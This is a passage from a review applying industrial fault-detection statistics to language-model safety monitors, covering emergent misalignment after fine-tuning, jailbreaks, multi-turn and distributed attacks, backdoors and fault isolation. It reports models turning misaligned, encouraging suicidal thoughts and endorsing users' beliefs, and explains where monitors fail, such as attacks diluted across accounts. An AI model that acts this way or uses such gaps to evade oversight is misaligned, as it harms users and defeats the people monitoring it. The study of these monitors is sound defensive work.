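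The evidence for the low false alarm rate also lacks variety, because the 12 harmless training runs in the main test all used one dataset of number sequences. The monitor flagged none of them, but even 12 independent runs without an alarm would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%. All five false alarms came from runs that later turned dangerous, so they might still have been useful to an engineer. However, the monitor rarely gave early warning. Of the 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the misbehaviour crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four.

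### Directions that do not carry over

Changing the training method changed both the size and the direction of the shift in activations. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, on Qwen2.5-32B. LoRA training on insecure code moved activations towards the misalignment persona, with cosines of 0.11 to 0.15, while secure code gave a cosine of about zero. This is the desired separation, but even at 0.15 the persona direction accounts for only about 2% of the squared length of the shift. Some of the insecure-code models had also been used to define the persona direction.

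Full fine-tuning moved activations about twice as far as LoRA did, and away from the persona direction, whatever the training data. If alarm limits were learned from LoRA fine-tunes, a limit on the size of the shift would tend to flag every full fine-tune, and a limit on its direction would tend to flag none. The models missed by the direction limit would not necessarily be misaligned, because the two methods also produced different behaviour.

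Nghiem and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied their LoRA-trained monitor to fully fine-tuned models. AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints at its old limit. On a larger Qwen model, it missed all of them before refitting and 16% afterward. If the starting model was already misaligned, the monitor failed even after refitting, because the "before" activations already contained the fault.

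Nadaf's results cast doubt on how specific the persona account is. Nadaf measured how strongly the first step of training on various texts would push Qwen2.5-14B towards misaligned answers. Ordinary harmless chat pushed slightly harder than insecure code, with a cosine of 0.023 against 0.019. An effect of intent appeared only when identical code was compared under different framings, and it was about 7% of the push the two framings shared. These figures describe changes to weights, not activations, but they suggest that almost any fine-tuning may move a model somewhat towards misalignment.

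The meaning of a direction can also change. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model encodes the same trait differently depending on the character it is playing. A direction extracted while the model plays its ordinary assistant character may therefore become less reliable once training or a long conversation has moved the model away from that character.

### A control limit for updates

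A plant engineer would probably ask how much harmless updates normally vary before judging a new one. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a limit of this kind, in which each reading is a whole training run. The researchers fine-tune a model on a small panel of harmless datasets and record how much more often it then picks the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions. A new fine-tune counts as misaligned only if its change is statistically significant and exceeds

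limit = average harmless change + k × spread of the harmless changes.

*k* is chosen separately for each model so that at most 5% of held-out harmless runs exceed the limit. The tests measure behaviour, but the same formula would work for the size of an activation shift or its movement along a persona vector.

The choice of which part of the activation to chart would matter. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. When training succeeded, activations shifted mostly in directions where they normally vary little. Shifts in the high-variance directions accompanied falling performance and collapse. In industrial monitoring terms, a successful update can raise SPE, and a rise in T² over the leading components is more worrying. A Mahalanobis distance over all directions could therefore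 make a successful update look highly abnormal. However, the collapse that Cai and colleagues studied was a loss of ability, and a model can become malicious without becoming less capable.

Reference data would be expensive to collect because a distribution-free limit with a 1% false alarm rate requires at least 99 harmless training runs, all on the same model and with the same training method.

Someone would also have to confirm that each of those runs was harmless, which innocent training data do not guarantee. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on ordinary human-written answers could produce misaligned replies within five to ten steps, although mostly in models that had also become incoherent. In Nadaf's experiments, models trained on the security-course version of the insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, at least as often as those trained on the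 plain version. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares 213 fine-tuned models with their originals and reports that the fine-tuned models were, on average, riskier in many categories but safer on copyright. Whether an update counts as an improvement or a fault can therefore depend on the measure.

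## Tests that watch a conversation or a stream of traffic over time

A before-and-after test compares two versions of a model at moments the engineer has chosen. But many faults start at an unknown time and may appear only as a run of slightly high readings. Industrial plants detect these faults with CUSUM and EWMA charts, which combine readings over time. In 2026, several research groups tried the same idea on language models, following the tokens of one response, the turns of a conversation or the requests reaching a service. Some groups chart activations, while others chart outputs, meaning the text itself or the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens.

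### Within one response

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, chart activations while the model writes. They found that a jailbreak's activations often still overlap with harmless ones at the end of the prompt, then move towards those of openly malicious requests as the reply takes shape. The move took more than 37 tokens on Llama-2-7B and was almost immediate on Vicuna-7B. Their monitor has four steps:

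1. Estimate the mean and covariance of activations for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions, at the eight layers where jailbreaks are most distinct.
2. For each new token, compute r = d_B − d_M, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the harmless mean minus the squared distance from the malicious mean.
3. Average *r* over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, then over the layers, and feed the result into an EWMA.
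4. If the EWMA stays above its limit for three tokens in a row, pause the reply and have a judge, by default the same model with a special prompt, decide whether the text so far is harmful.

If both groups follow normal distributions, then apart from a constant, *r* is twice the logarithm of how much more probable the activation is under the malicious group than under the harmless one. A CUSUM designed to detect a change from harmless to malicious would add up the same quantity. Because TrajGuard needs labelled malicious instructions, it is closer to a probe than to an anomaly score.

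Detection took an average of 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks and 86 for the slowest. On Vicuna-7B, the attack success rate fell from 75% to 5%. Without the judge, the chart added 18.4 percentage points to the false alarm rate on harmless prompts, compared with 1.0 point for the full system. The judge alone, called every 40 tokens, also added 1.0 point, but it delayed each reply by 750 milliseconds, compared with 190 for the full system. The low false alarm rate therefore came from the judge, and the activation chart mainly saved time. The comparison removed either the judge or the whole chart, so it does not measure how much the smoothing over tokens contributed.

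Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested accumulation directly, using an output signal. They look for adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an algorithm has optimised and added to the end of a harmful request. At each token of the prompt, they compute the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

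H = −Σ p log p,

which is high when many different tokens could plausibly come next. The system prompt serves as the reference set. Its median entropy and typical spread give the scale for the user's tokens, which then go into a one-sided CUSUM. The baseline needs no recorded traffic, but the researchers did use labelled attacks to set the limit.

They tested the method on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, chosen so that average perplexity could not separate the two groups. On Llama-2-7B, they also compared the CUSUM with a detector that judges each prompt by its highest-scoring token.

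| Signal | Highest token: F1 / AUROC | CUSUM: F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Improbability of the actual token | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.87 / 0.92 |

Accumulating either signal over time helped more than switching from one to the other. Across six models, the entropy CUSUM beat the best perplexity window by up to 0.08 in F1, but the two were nearly tied on Vicuna-7B.

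False alarms were still frequent. On Llama-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts that raised an alarm were attacks, and in all of these the alarm came inside the suffix. Together with the F1 score, this implies a detection rate of about 84% and a false alarm rate of about 22%. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using the chart to choose which prompts to send to a slower safety classifier. In a stream where 4.2% of prompts were attacks, this cut the classifier's calls by up to 42% without lowering its F1.

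The system prompt may also be a poor reference. The main tests used a CUSUM allowance *k* of 0, but −0.5 gave a better F1 on all six models. A negative allowance adds to the sum at every token, which should cause constant false alarms if the chart is centred on normal operation. The improvement suggests that users' harmless text usually has lower entropy than the system prompt.

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) applies a similar idea to the activations of intermediate layers, converting them into next-token probabilities and tracking the entropy of those probabilities through the prompt. The paper reports that the mean and variance of the entropy were weak indicators of whether a prompt was a jailbreak, while its changes from token to token were more informative.

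How quickly could any such monitor react? Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, answers this for hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that models sometimes produce. The signals are outputs: statistics of the text, checks on whether it follows from the source, and token probabilities. A classical theorem gives an approximate lower bound on the average delay,

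delay ≥ ln γ / D.

Here γ is the average run length between false alarms, and *D* is the average evidence each token provides once the hallucination has begun, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. With γ = 100 tokens and an estimated *D* of 3.5, the minimum delay is 4.6/3.5, or 1.3 tokens, though real detectors took much longer.

| Detector, at one false alarm per 100 tokens | Average delay when it caught the hallucination | Hallucinations caught |
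|---|---|---|
| Linear score, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The CUSUM detector caught the fewest hallucinations, but it was the fastest when it did catch one. If a miss counts as the longest possible delay, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes 12.9 tokens of the reduction in delay from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens to the better score for individual tokens and 4.5 to accumulation. The remaining 1.9 could be chance.

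Even these results involve too many false alarms for most uses. The responses averaged about 120 tokens, so at one false alarm per 100 tokens, about 70% of accurate responses would trigger at least one if the tokens were independent. Limiting false alarms to 1% of responses would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens. The theoretical minimum delay would rise only to 2.6 tokens, but the real detectors would miss even more hallucinations.

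### Within a conversation or task

Some attackers lead a model towards a harmful answer through a series of innocent-looking messages. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply a CUSUM to activations from turn to turn to detect this. Before each reply, their monitor reads one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and a small network trained on labelled attacks turns the activation into a risk *r* between 0 and 1. The chart adds up the log-odds of that risk,

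Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + ln(rₜ/(1 − rₜ)) − κ),

where κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. Suppose κ is −3 and the limit is 4. Three turns with risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 take the sum to 0.8, 2.4 and 4.6, so the monitor raises an alarm on the third turn although no single turn looked more likely harmful than not. When the sum is close to the limit, a second small model simulates the next three turns with attack messages and with harmless ones. The monitor raises an early alarm if the attack messages push the simulated sum much higher.

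On three benchmarks, SafeDream raised the alarm 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the first harmful reply on average, with false alarms on 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. Five classifiers that judged each turn separately raised the alarm after the harmful reply on average, with false alarm rates of 12% to 24%. This comparison does not show how much accumulating evidence across turns helped, because those classifiers read text and SafeDream had trained on other conversations from the same benchmarks. Yan and colleagues credit the simulated turns with most of the early warning and the CUSUM with keeping false alarms down.

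This chart may work poorly on long harmless conversations. Because κ equals the harmless average, the sum has no tendency to fall back towards zero in normal operation, and random variation makes its typical height grow with the square root of the number of turns. Conversations in one of the benchmarks averaged fewer than nine turns, too few to show much of this growth.

Earlier turns in a conversation do not always have much effect on the model's current state. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position between its usual assistant character and other characters, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous turn. In one conversation, a model told to play a corrupt information broker returned to its usual range after several ordinary how-to questions, then refused the next harmful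 request in half of the reruns. A CUSUM could still have been above its limit at that point, because its total includes the deviations in earlier turns.

Lu and colleagues also corrected the drift, which makes their work the closest counterpart to a control limit with automatic corrective action. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation *h* only if its component along the assistant direction *v* falls below a limit τ:

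h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

If *v* has length 1, τ is 10 and the component is 7, the method adds 3 units of *v*, but if the component is 12, it leaves the activation unchanged. The researchers applied this at every token, in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign the model a character fell by nearly 60%, and scores on four tests of ability did not fall. When they replayed the conversation in which Llama had encouraged suicidal thoughts, the capped model recognised the user's distress.

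The cap is much tighter than a plant's control limit. It is set at the 25th percentile of 912,000 replies, many of them written in character. That percentile is close to the average for ordinary assistant replies, so the cap may alter a large share of normal activations, whereas a 3-sigma limit would leave nearly all of them unchanged. In that respect, capping is closer to continuous control than to fault detection. The 60% reduction was measured on single jailbreak prompts, using the same benchmarks that the researchers used to choose the cap and the layers. The evidence that capping corrects gradual drift consists of a few replayed conversations.

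Agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of tool calls, can also go wrong partway through. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, monitors their outputs: the text of each step, the probabilities of its tokens, and records such as which tool the agent used. A small recurrent network, fitted only to healthy runs, predicts each step from the earlier ones. A separate CUSUM tracks the prediction errors for each type of signal, and the alarm limit allows false alarms on 5% of the healthy runs used to set it.

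The benefit of this design depended on how long a run continued after the failure began. Its detection rate exceeded that of a Mahalanobis distance that scores each step separately by 9 percentage points when at most three steps remained, by 14 points with four to eight, and by 40 points with nine or more. Many real failures end too soon to benefit. In an outside collection of agent runs, 61% of the failures ended within three steps. The monitor detected only 4.8% of failures overall with its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate. Among failures with at least nine steps left, it detected 51%, compared with 17% for the Mahalanobis distance.

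The monitor also needed recalibration for each model. After calibration on a Qwen model, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs by a Llama model doing matched tasks, and its AUROC was 0.53. Recalibrating it on the Llama model's healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

Simple checks did better than the statistical monitor on tasks with a verifiable result. Dubey wrote checks that recompute an agent's stated total from the data its tools returned. They caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. When a check failed, the system returned the agent to its last information-gathering step and told it which one. This rescued 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% when the agent simply retried from the same step.

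### Across many users

Xie argues for monitoring over a longer period, with each completed interaction as one reading. The question then changes from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?" The engineer computes a score *Z* for each interaction, such as a measure of safety or of how often users correct the model, and combines the scores so far into a statistic *W*. The monitor raises an alarm at

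τ = the first t for which Wₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b,

where the limit *b* controls false alarms. An alarm may lead the company to recalibrate the system, switch to a fallback, call in human reviewers or suspend a feature. If the system really has changed, guarantees based on earlier data may no longer hold, and the engineer may have to establish them again. Xie makes this case from statistical theory and offers no experiment.

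A CUSUM relies on a fault persisting, but successive requests usually come from unrelated users, so a jailbreak in one request is weak evidence of a jailbreak in the next. A faulty update, like the one behind Grok's extremist posts, affects every request once it goes live. A chart of all traffic is therefore better suited to detecting faults in the weights or the serving system than to detecting jailbreaks.

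An engineer can keep a separate chart for each user, but an attacker can spread requests over many accounts. The attack is then heavily diluted in the combined traffic. The theorem Itkin used gives a rough idea of the effect. For normally distributed scores, a shift of δ standard deviations provides δ²/2 units of evidence per reading. Suppose attack requests score three standard deviations above normal, the chart tracks only the mean, and its limit allows one false alarm per 10,000 requests.

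| Attack's share of traffic | Shift in the mean score | Approximate minimum delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 2 requests |
| 10% | 0.3 | 200 requests |
| 5% | 0.15 | 820 requests |

Halving the attack's share makes the delay about four times as long. This calculation ignores the extra spread that the attack requests add.

A batch test collects many requests and, without relying on their order, tests whether they could plausibly have come from the same distribution as a reference set. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, applies a two-sample test to a model's activations. The method requires a reference set free of attacks but no examples of attacks. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample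 tests did. It also identifies which features of the activations differ. These features revealed two nearly unrelated groups of jailbreaks, those that wrap the request in elaborate instructions and those that are direct.

One standard two-sample test is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a function *k* that is close to 1 for two similar vectors and close to 0 for two very different ones, and computes

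MMD² = average k within the batch + average k within the reference set − 2 × average k between the two.

If the batch and the reference set come from the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If a share ρ of the batch comes from an attack, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for a batch made up entirely of attack traffic. An attack that makes up 5% of the batch therefore gives only 1/400 of that value. Larger batches help because they reduce random variation in the statistic.

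*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) measures the effect of dilution. In model extraction, an attacker sends a service many queries and uses the replies to train a copy of its model. The researchers tested batches of 1,500 queries, using vectors from a separate small text model rather than the monitored model's activations. They ran other detectors on the same batches for comparison, including one based on the Mahalanobis distance.

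| Share of attack queries in the batch | Batches flagged by MMD | Batches flagged by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% |

The Mahalanobis distance caught more of the 5% attacks than MMD, but raised nearly 50 times as many false alarms. The limit for MMD was the 95th percentile of scores from single comparisons of two harmless batches. MMD's false alarm rate was below the expected 5%, probably because the test averages each new batch's score over 20 reference batches, which reduces random variation. A lower limit would probably catch more of the 5% attacks.

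At 0.3%, a service with 10,000 queries a day would see a false alarm about every 50 days, but only if its harmless traffic still matched the reference set. A new customer sending 10% of the queries, all in Swahili, could trigger an alarm just as an attack of that size would.

Small serving faults would be hard to detect this way. Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in its worst hour. If the misrouted requests had looked different from the rest, the expected MMD² would have been 400 times as large in the worst hour as at the start.

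A batch alarm also does not identify an attacker. The test statistic is an average over pairs of queries, so it can exceed its limit even when each query looks ordinary by itself. If 5% of the queries in a batch of 1,500 come from an attack, blocking the whole batch would refuse 1,425 harmless queries to stop 75, or 19 for every attack query. The features found by the activation test may narrow the search to a type of prompt, but many harmless users may send prompts of the same type.

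A monitor can also group requests by meaning instead of by time or account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that stores each new request with earlier ones on related subjects. In rare cases, it passes suspicious transcripts to a second monitor, which checks whether they belong to one coordinated attack. In simulated traffic, it detected cyberattacks split across many conversations more often and earlier than a monitor that evaluated each conversation separately. This advantage was much smaller when the ratio of harmless to attack traffic was 100 to 1 than when it was 10 to 1. The method groups requests by their text, but an engineer with access to the model could try grouping them by the activations they produce.

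## Tests of fault isolation: locating the cause of an alarm

An alarm means that a statistic has crossed its limit. T² and SPE each combine all the sensor readings into one number, so the alarm alone doesn't show where the fault is. Fault isolation traces that number back to a part of the plant. The engineer still has to find out why that part failed, but has far fewer places to look.

The operator of a language model may want to know which input set off the alarm, which component of the model was responsible, or what kind of fault it was. Identifying the input is enough to refuse a prompt, but the operator has to identify the component to repair the model. The kind of fault determines which response makes sense, since the operator may refuse a single request after a jailbreak but withdraw the model after finding a backdoor.

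### Contribution plots and smearing

Plant engineers usually start with a contribution plot, a bar chart that divides the alarm statistic among the sensors. It is by far the most popular method, according to Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, because it is easy to compute and needs no records of earlier faults. For SPE, each sensor's contribution is its squared residual,

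cᵢ = (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².

Suppose three sensors normally move together, and the PCA model keeps one component, along (1, 1, 1). The model then approximates each sensor's reading by the average of all three. Now suppose sensor 1 develops a fault of size 3 while the true values are all zero.

| | Sensor 1 (faulty) | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Approximation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
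| Residual | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Contribution to SPE | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The faulty sensor has the tallest bar, but healthy sensors account for a third of the SPE. Engineers call this smearing. The faulty reading raises the average, which makes the healthy readings look too low.

Smearing can prevent isolation. With only two sensors, the same fault gives a residual of (1.5, −1.5), so the contributions tie at 2.25 each. The residual shows that the sensors disagree, but not which one is wrong. With three sensors and a fault of size 3 in both sensor 1 and sensor 2, the residual is (1, 1, −2), and the healthy sensor has the largest contribution.

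T² can be divided up too. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among the players. The share of sensor *i* is

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × [S⁻¹(x − x̄)]ᵢ,

and the shares add up to T². *Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* (2024) notes that no other division based on the same marginal contributions has a certain set of desirable properties. Even so, the largest share can belong to a healthy sensor. Take the two thermometers with a correlation of 0.9, and suppose the first reads three standard deviations too high.

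| True value at both thermometers | Reading | Faulty thermometer's share of T² | Healthy thermometer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | 100% | 0% |
| −1.5 | (1.5, −1.5) | 50% | 50% |
| −3 | (0, −3) | 0% | 100% |

The fault is identical in all three rows. Only the pipe's temperature differs, yet the answer changes from right to wrong.

### Reconstruction-based contributions

Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, measure how far the alarm statistic would fall if an engineer replaced one sensor's reading with the value that minimises it. For SPE, this reconstruction-based contribution is

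RBCᵢ = (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / c̃ᵢᵢ,

where c̃ᵢᵢ is the fraction of a change in sensor *i* that shows up in its own residual. In the three-sensor example it is 2/3 for every sensor, so the contributions are 6, 1.5 and 1.5. Correcting sensor 1 removes the whole SPE of 6, while correcting either healthy sensor removes only a quarter of it.

Alcala and Qin proved that when a single sensor has a fault large enough to make normal variation negligible, no healthy sensor has a larger reconstruction-based contribution than the faulty one. This guarantee holds for SPE, T² and an index that combines them, but ordinary contribution plots don't have it.

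The guarantee allows ties, however. Suppose the model discards a single component, with direction (6, 3, 2)/7, and sensor 3 has a fault of size 7. The ordinary contributions are 2.94, 0.73 and 0.33, so the faulty sensor has the smallest. The reconstruction-based contributions are all 4, because SPE checks only one relation among the three sensors here, and adjusting any one of them would restore it. The tie avoids a wrong answer but doesn't help the engineer identify the faulty sensor.

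For smaller faults, Alcala and Qin simulated a six-sensor process and added 2,000 faults of random size, each to a single sensor. Among the faults that SPE detected, the ordinary SPE contributions identified the right sensor 78.3% of the time and the reconstruction-based ones 90.9%. Using the combined index to isolate the same faults raised these figures to 95.3% and 97.9%.

These results do not extend to several faults at once. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues report that none of the three standard types of contribution guarantees a correct answer when two sensors fail together. In their simulations of such faults, ordinary SPE contributions were right at most 7% of the time. Ranking the sensors by how far each reading was from that sensor's mean worked better than any of the contribution methods. This ranking also works in the three-sensor example with two faults, where the readings are 3,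 3 and 0.

They therefore advise engineers to detect faults with a multivariate statistic but isolate them with individual readings, unless the principal components have a clear physical meaning. PCA describes which sensors vary together, but not which one drives the others.

### Fault signatures and causal maps

If a plant has records of earlier faults, engineers can compare a new alarm with them. The comparison can identify the fault as well as the sensor, but the records are often scarce because plants are designed to avoid faults.

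Nguyen and Chioua (2024), in *Interpretable Propagation Path Neural Network for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, built a library of the paths along which eight Tennessee Eastman faults spread from one variable to the next. Their network, trained on 18 labelled runs of each fault, classified 92.9% of test samples correctly. A network that used the layout of the whole plant classified 95.5% correctly. Nguyen and Chioua chose only faults whose paths other researchers had already worked out, because there is no established set of true paths to test against. Their network must label every sample as normal or as one of the eight faults, so it cannot report a new fault.

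A causal map requires knowledge of the plant but no examples of faults. Chiang and Braatz drew one for the Tennessee Eastman process from engineering knowledge and checked it against correlations in normal data. They then marked each variable that behaved abnormally and each causal link that no longer held.

Their results on the loss of feed A show why it matters to isolate a fault quickly. Fifteen minutes after the fault began, only the valve for feed A was over its limit. After two hours, 21 of the 52 variables were over their limits, and after 20 hours, 46 were. In another test, they combined this fault with a step in the reactor's cooling-water temperature. Two separate groups of abnormal variables appeared within three minutes, but by 75 minutes the larger fault had masked the smaller one.

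Chiang and Braatz count the valve as a correct identification of the root cause. Identifying it located the right pipe, but the valve had not failed. The control system had opened it fully because the feed had disappeared. The component with the strongest signal may therefore be responding to the fault rather than causing it, and adjusting that component may not help.

### What takes the place of a labelled sensor

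When an alarm points to "feed A valve", an engineer knows which pipe to inspect. An engineer could just as easily compute how much each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation contributed to an alarm, but learning that number 2,107 contributed most would seldom suggest what to do. Reading the numbers one at a time, as engineers do with sensors as a fallback, fails for the same reason. Researchers have tried three main substitutes.

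The simplest unit for locating a fault is the layer. Layers have a known order, which supplies part of the causal map, but each one handles many tasks at once. The features learned by a sparse autoencoder, such as GPT-4o's toxic persona feature, are finer-grained, and OpenAI describes them as often interpretable by humans. However, *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, cites a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. The remaining option is to choose a concept in advance and find a direction for it in the activations, as researchers do with persona vectors.

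A feature that contributes heavily to an alarm may be its cause. Researchers can test this by rerunning the model on exactly the same input with one component changed, which they can't do with an industrial plant. They can ablate the feature, removing it from the activation, to see whether the fault disappears. They can also steer with it, adding it to an ordinary activation to see whether the fault appears.

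### Which input?

A monitor that scores each prompt separately shows which prompt caused the alarm. Finding the part of a long prompt responsible is harder. The entropy CUSUM locates optimised suffixes because it processes one token at a time. LCF, the chart of changes between layers, uses only the last token of the prompt, so its score does not show where in the prompt the cause lies.

An engineer could look for the cause of an alarm by removing one passage of the prompt at a time and scoring it again. The prompt injection tests in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* suggest this would work. Adding an instruction to a clean email or programming question raised the score in at least 99 of 100 pairs in every test. Longer injections tended to raise the score less, so the extra length was not the reason. But the researchers already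 knew where the injected text was, and they did not test a search for it.

For backdoors, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces predictions back to individual tokens. In certain attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens, backdoored models gave the trigger much more weight than clean models did, and the trigger had more influence on the prediction. An engineer who did not know the trigger could look for tokens with unusually high weight, although an ordinary important word might also stand out.

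Batch tests are the least useful for locating the cause of an alarm, because the alarm covers the whole batch. Liu and colleagues argue that batch-level alarms match how operators usually handle alerts about traffic.

### Which component?

The best test of isolation uses a fault whose mechanism is already known. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case in Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors. Three Latin words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and three others make it switch to German. Earlier work had traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early attention heads combine the trigger words at the last token, the middle layers carry the signal forward, and the final layer converts it into French output.

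Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the models and looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. Without the translation requests as a control, a feature for French in general could be mistaken for one that detects the trigger. They then ablated these features and steered with them. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the larger model for two autoencoder designs, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. The figures in a row may come from different training runs.

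| Trigger | Autoencoder and its training text | Detection of trigger (F1) | Clean prompts switched by steering | Fall in triggered switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | JumpReLU, ordinary text | 0.95 | 95% | 38 points |
| French | JumpReLU, extra triggers | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| French | Matryoshka, extra triggers | 1.00 | 2% | 6 points |
| German | JumpReLU, ordinary text | 0.95 | 7% | 2 points |

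Two sets of features detected the French trigger perfectly, but only one gave much control over the behaviour. Features taken from a layer's attention and feed-forward parts, before their output joins the main activation, were also often good detectors, but ablating them rarely stopped the switch. Like the valve in the chemical plant, these features responded to the fault but were not a useful place to repair it.

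The results show that at least a simple backdoor can be isolated to a few features. However, Antoun and colleagues already knew the trigger and used the known mechanism to decide where to look. Triggers also appeared in about 1% of the training examples for the autoencoder with the best ablation result, compared with 0.02% in the ordinary text. An operator facing an unknown backdoor would not have these advantages.

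*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested whole attention heads by making one at a time spread its attention evenly over the preceding tokens, which stopped it from picking out a trigger. In the layers most involved in the backdoor, this reduced the attack's success by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. These heads are evidently part of the cause, but the attack's remaining success suggests that other parts of the model also carry the backdoor. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a similar method from earlier work, which ranks heads by how much ablating each one affects the backdoor's output on average.

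Intervening on millions of features one by one would take too long, so researchers first need a shortlist. The obvious method is to choose the features whose activity changed most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared it with attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular reply. If *a* is the activation, ā its average over many prompts, *d* the feature's direction and *g* the gradient of the reply's log-loss (a measure of how improbable the reply was), the attribution is

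δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d).

Suppose feature A is 10 units above its average but hardly affects the reply, with g·d = −0.01, while feature B is only 4 units above its average, with g·d = −0.5. Ranking by activity puts A first, but attribution puts B first, with a score of 2 against 0.1. Attribution resembles the reconstruction-based contribution used in plants, because both estimate what would change if one component returned to normal. Attribution measures the effect on the model's reply, however, rather than on the alarm statistic.

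Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested both rankings on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and on another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. In both cases, more features could increase or reduce the misbehaviour among the top 100 by attribution than among the top 100 by change in activity. Their method requires good and bad replies to the same prompts, so it can be used only after someone has recognised the misbehaviour.

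The cause can also be a feature that has become less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Several related to a helpful assistant, and interventions linked them to good behaviour. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reports a similar effect in jailbreaks. The researchers reworded harmful prompts that a model had refused, without changing the request, until it complied. The features that support refusal became less active. The model also complied more often when the researchers left the prompt alone and strengthened other features that suppress the refusal features.

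A serious problem with contribution plots based on harmless traffic is that they can miss a refusal feature suppressed by a jailbreak. The feature is probably almost inactive on harmless prompts, because there is nothing to refuse. If a jailbreak keeps it inactive, its activity looks normal and its contribution is close to zero, even though its inactivity allowed the harmful reply. To detect the suppression, an engineer would have to compare the feature's activity on the jailbreak with its activity on a plain version of the same request.

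A behaviour may also depend on many features together. *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features* (2026) cites evidence that refusal is spread over several features. This corresponds to a fault in several sensors at once, where none of the contribution methods used in industrial plants is guaranteed to identify the faulty sensors correctly.

Named directions have had some success. *From Stories to Features* (2026) found that the optimised suffixes of GCG jailbreaks, which look like gibberish, consistently moved activations along directions towards safety-related concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. Steering in the opposite direction strongly reduced the attacks' success. The directions are therefore useful for defence, but this result is weaker evidence about the cause, since steering a model away from harmful content might also stop an attack that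 worked in some other way.

The features returned by the batch test of activations have less support. According to *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, the two groups these features revealed among jailbreaks also appear in harmless data. The features may therefore describe how people write prompts. The paper's abstract mentions no intervention to test whether the features affect the model's behaviour.

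### Which kind of fault?

If different faults disturbed different layers, an engineer could infer the type of fault from the depth of the disturbance. The LCF researchers report that jailbreaks caused their largest deviations in early layers, prompt injections in middle layers, and backdoors in later layers that varied by model. They suggest that the odd wording of jailbreaks disrupts early processing, that injected instructions compete with the user's request in the middle layers, and that backdoors act where the model selects its output.

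They call this evidence "preliminary", and their detailed results contain many exceptions. For each of the 56 backdoored models, they found the single layer that best separated triggered prompts from clean ones.

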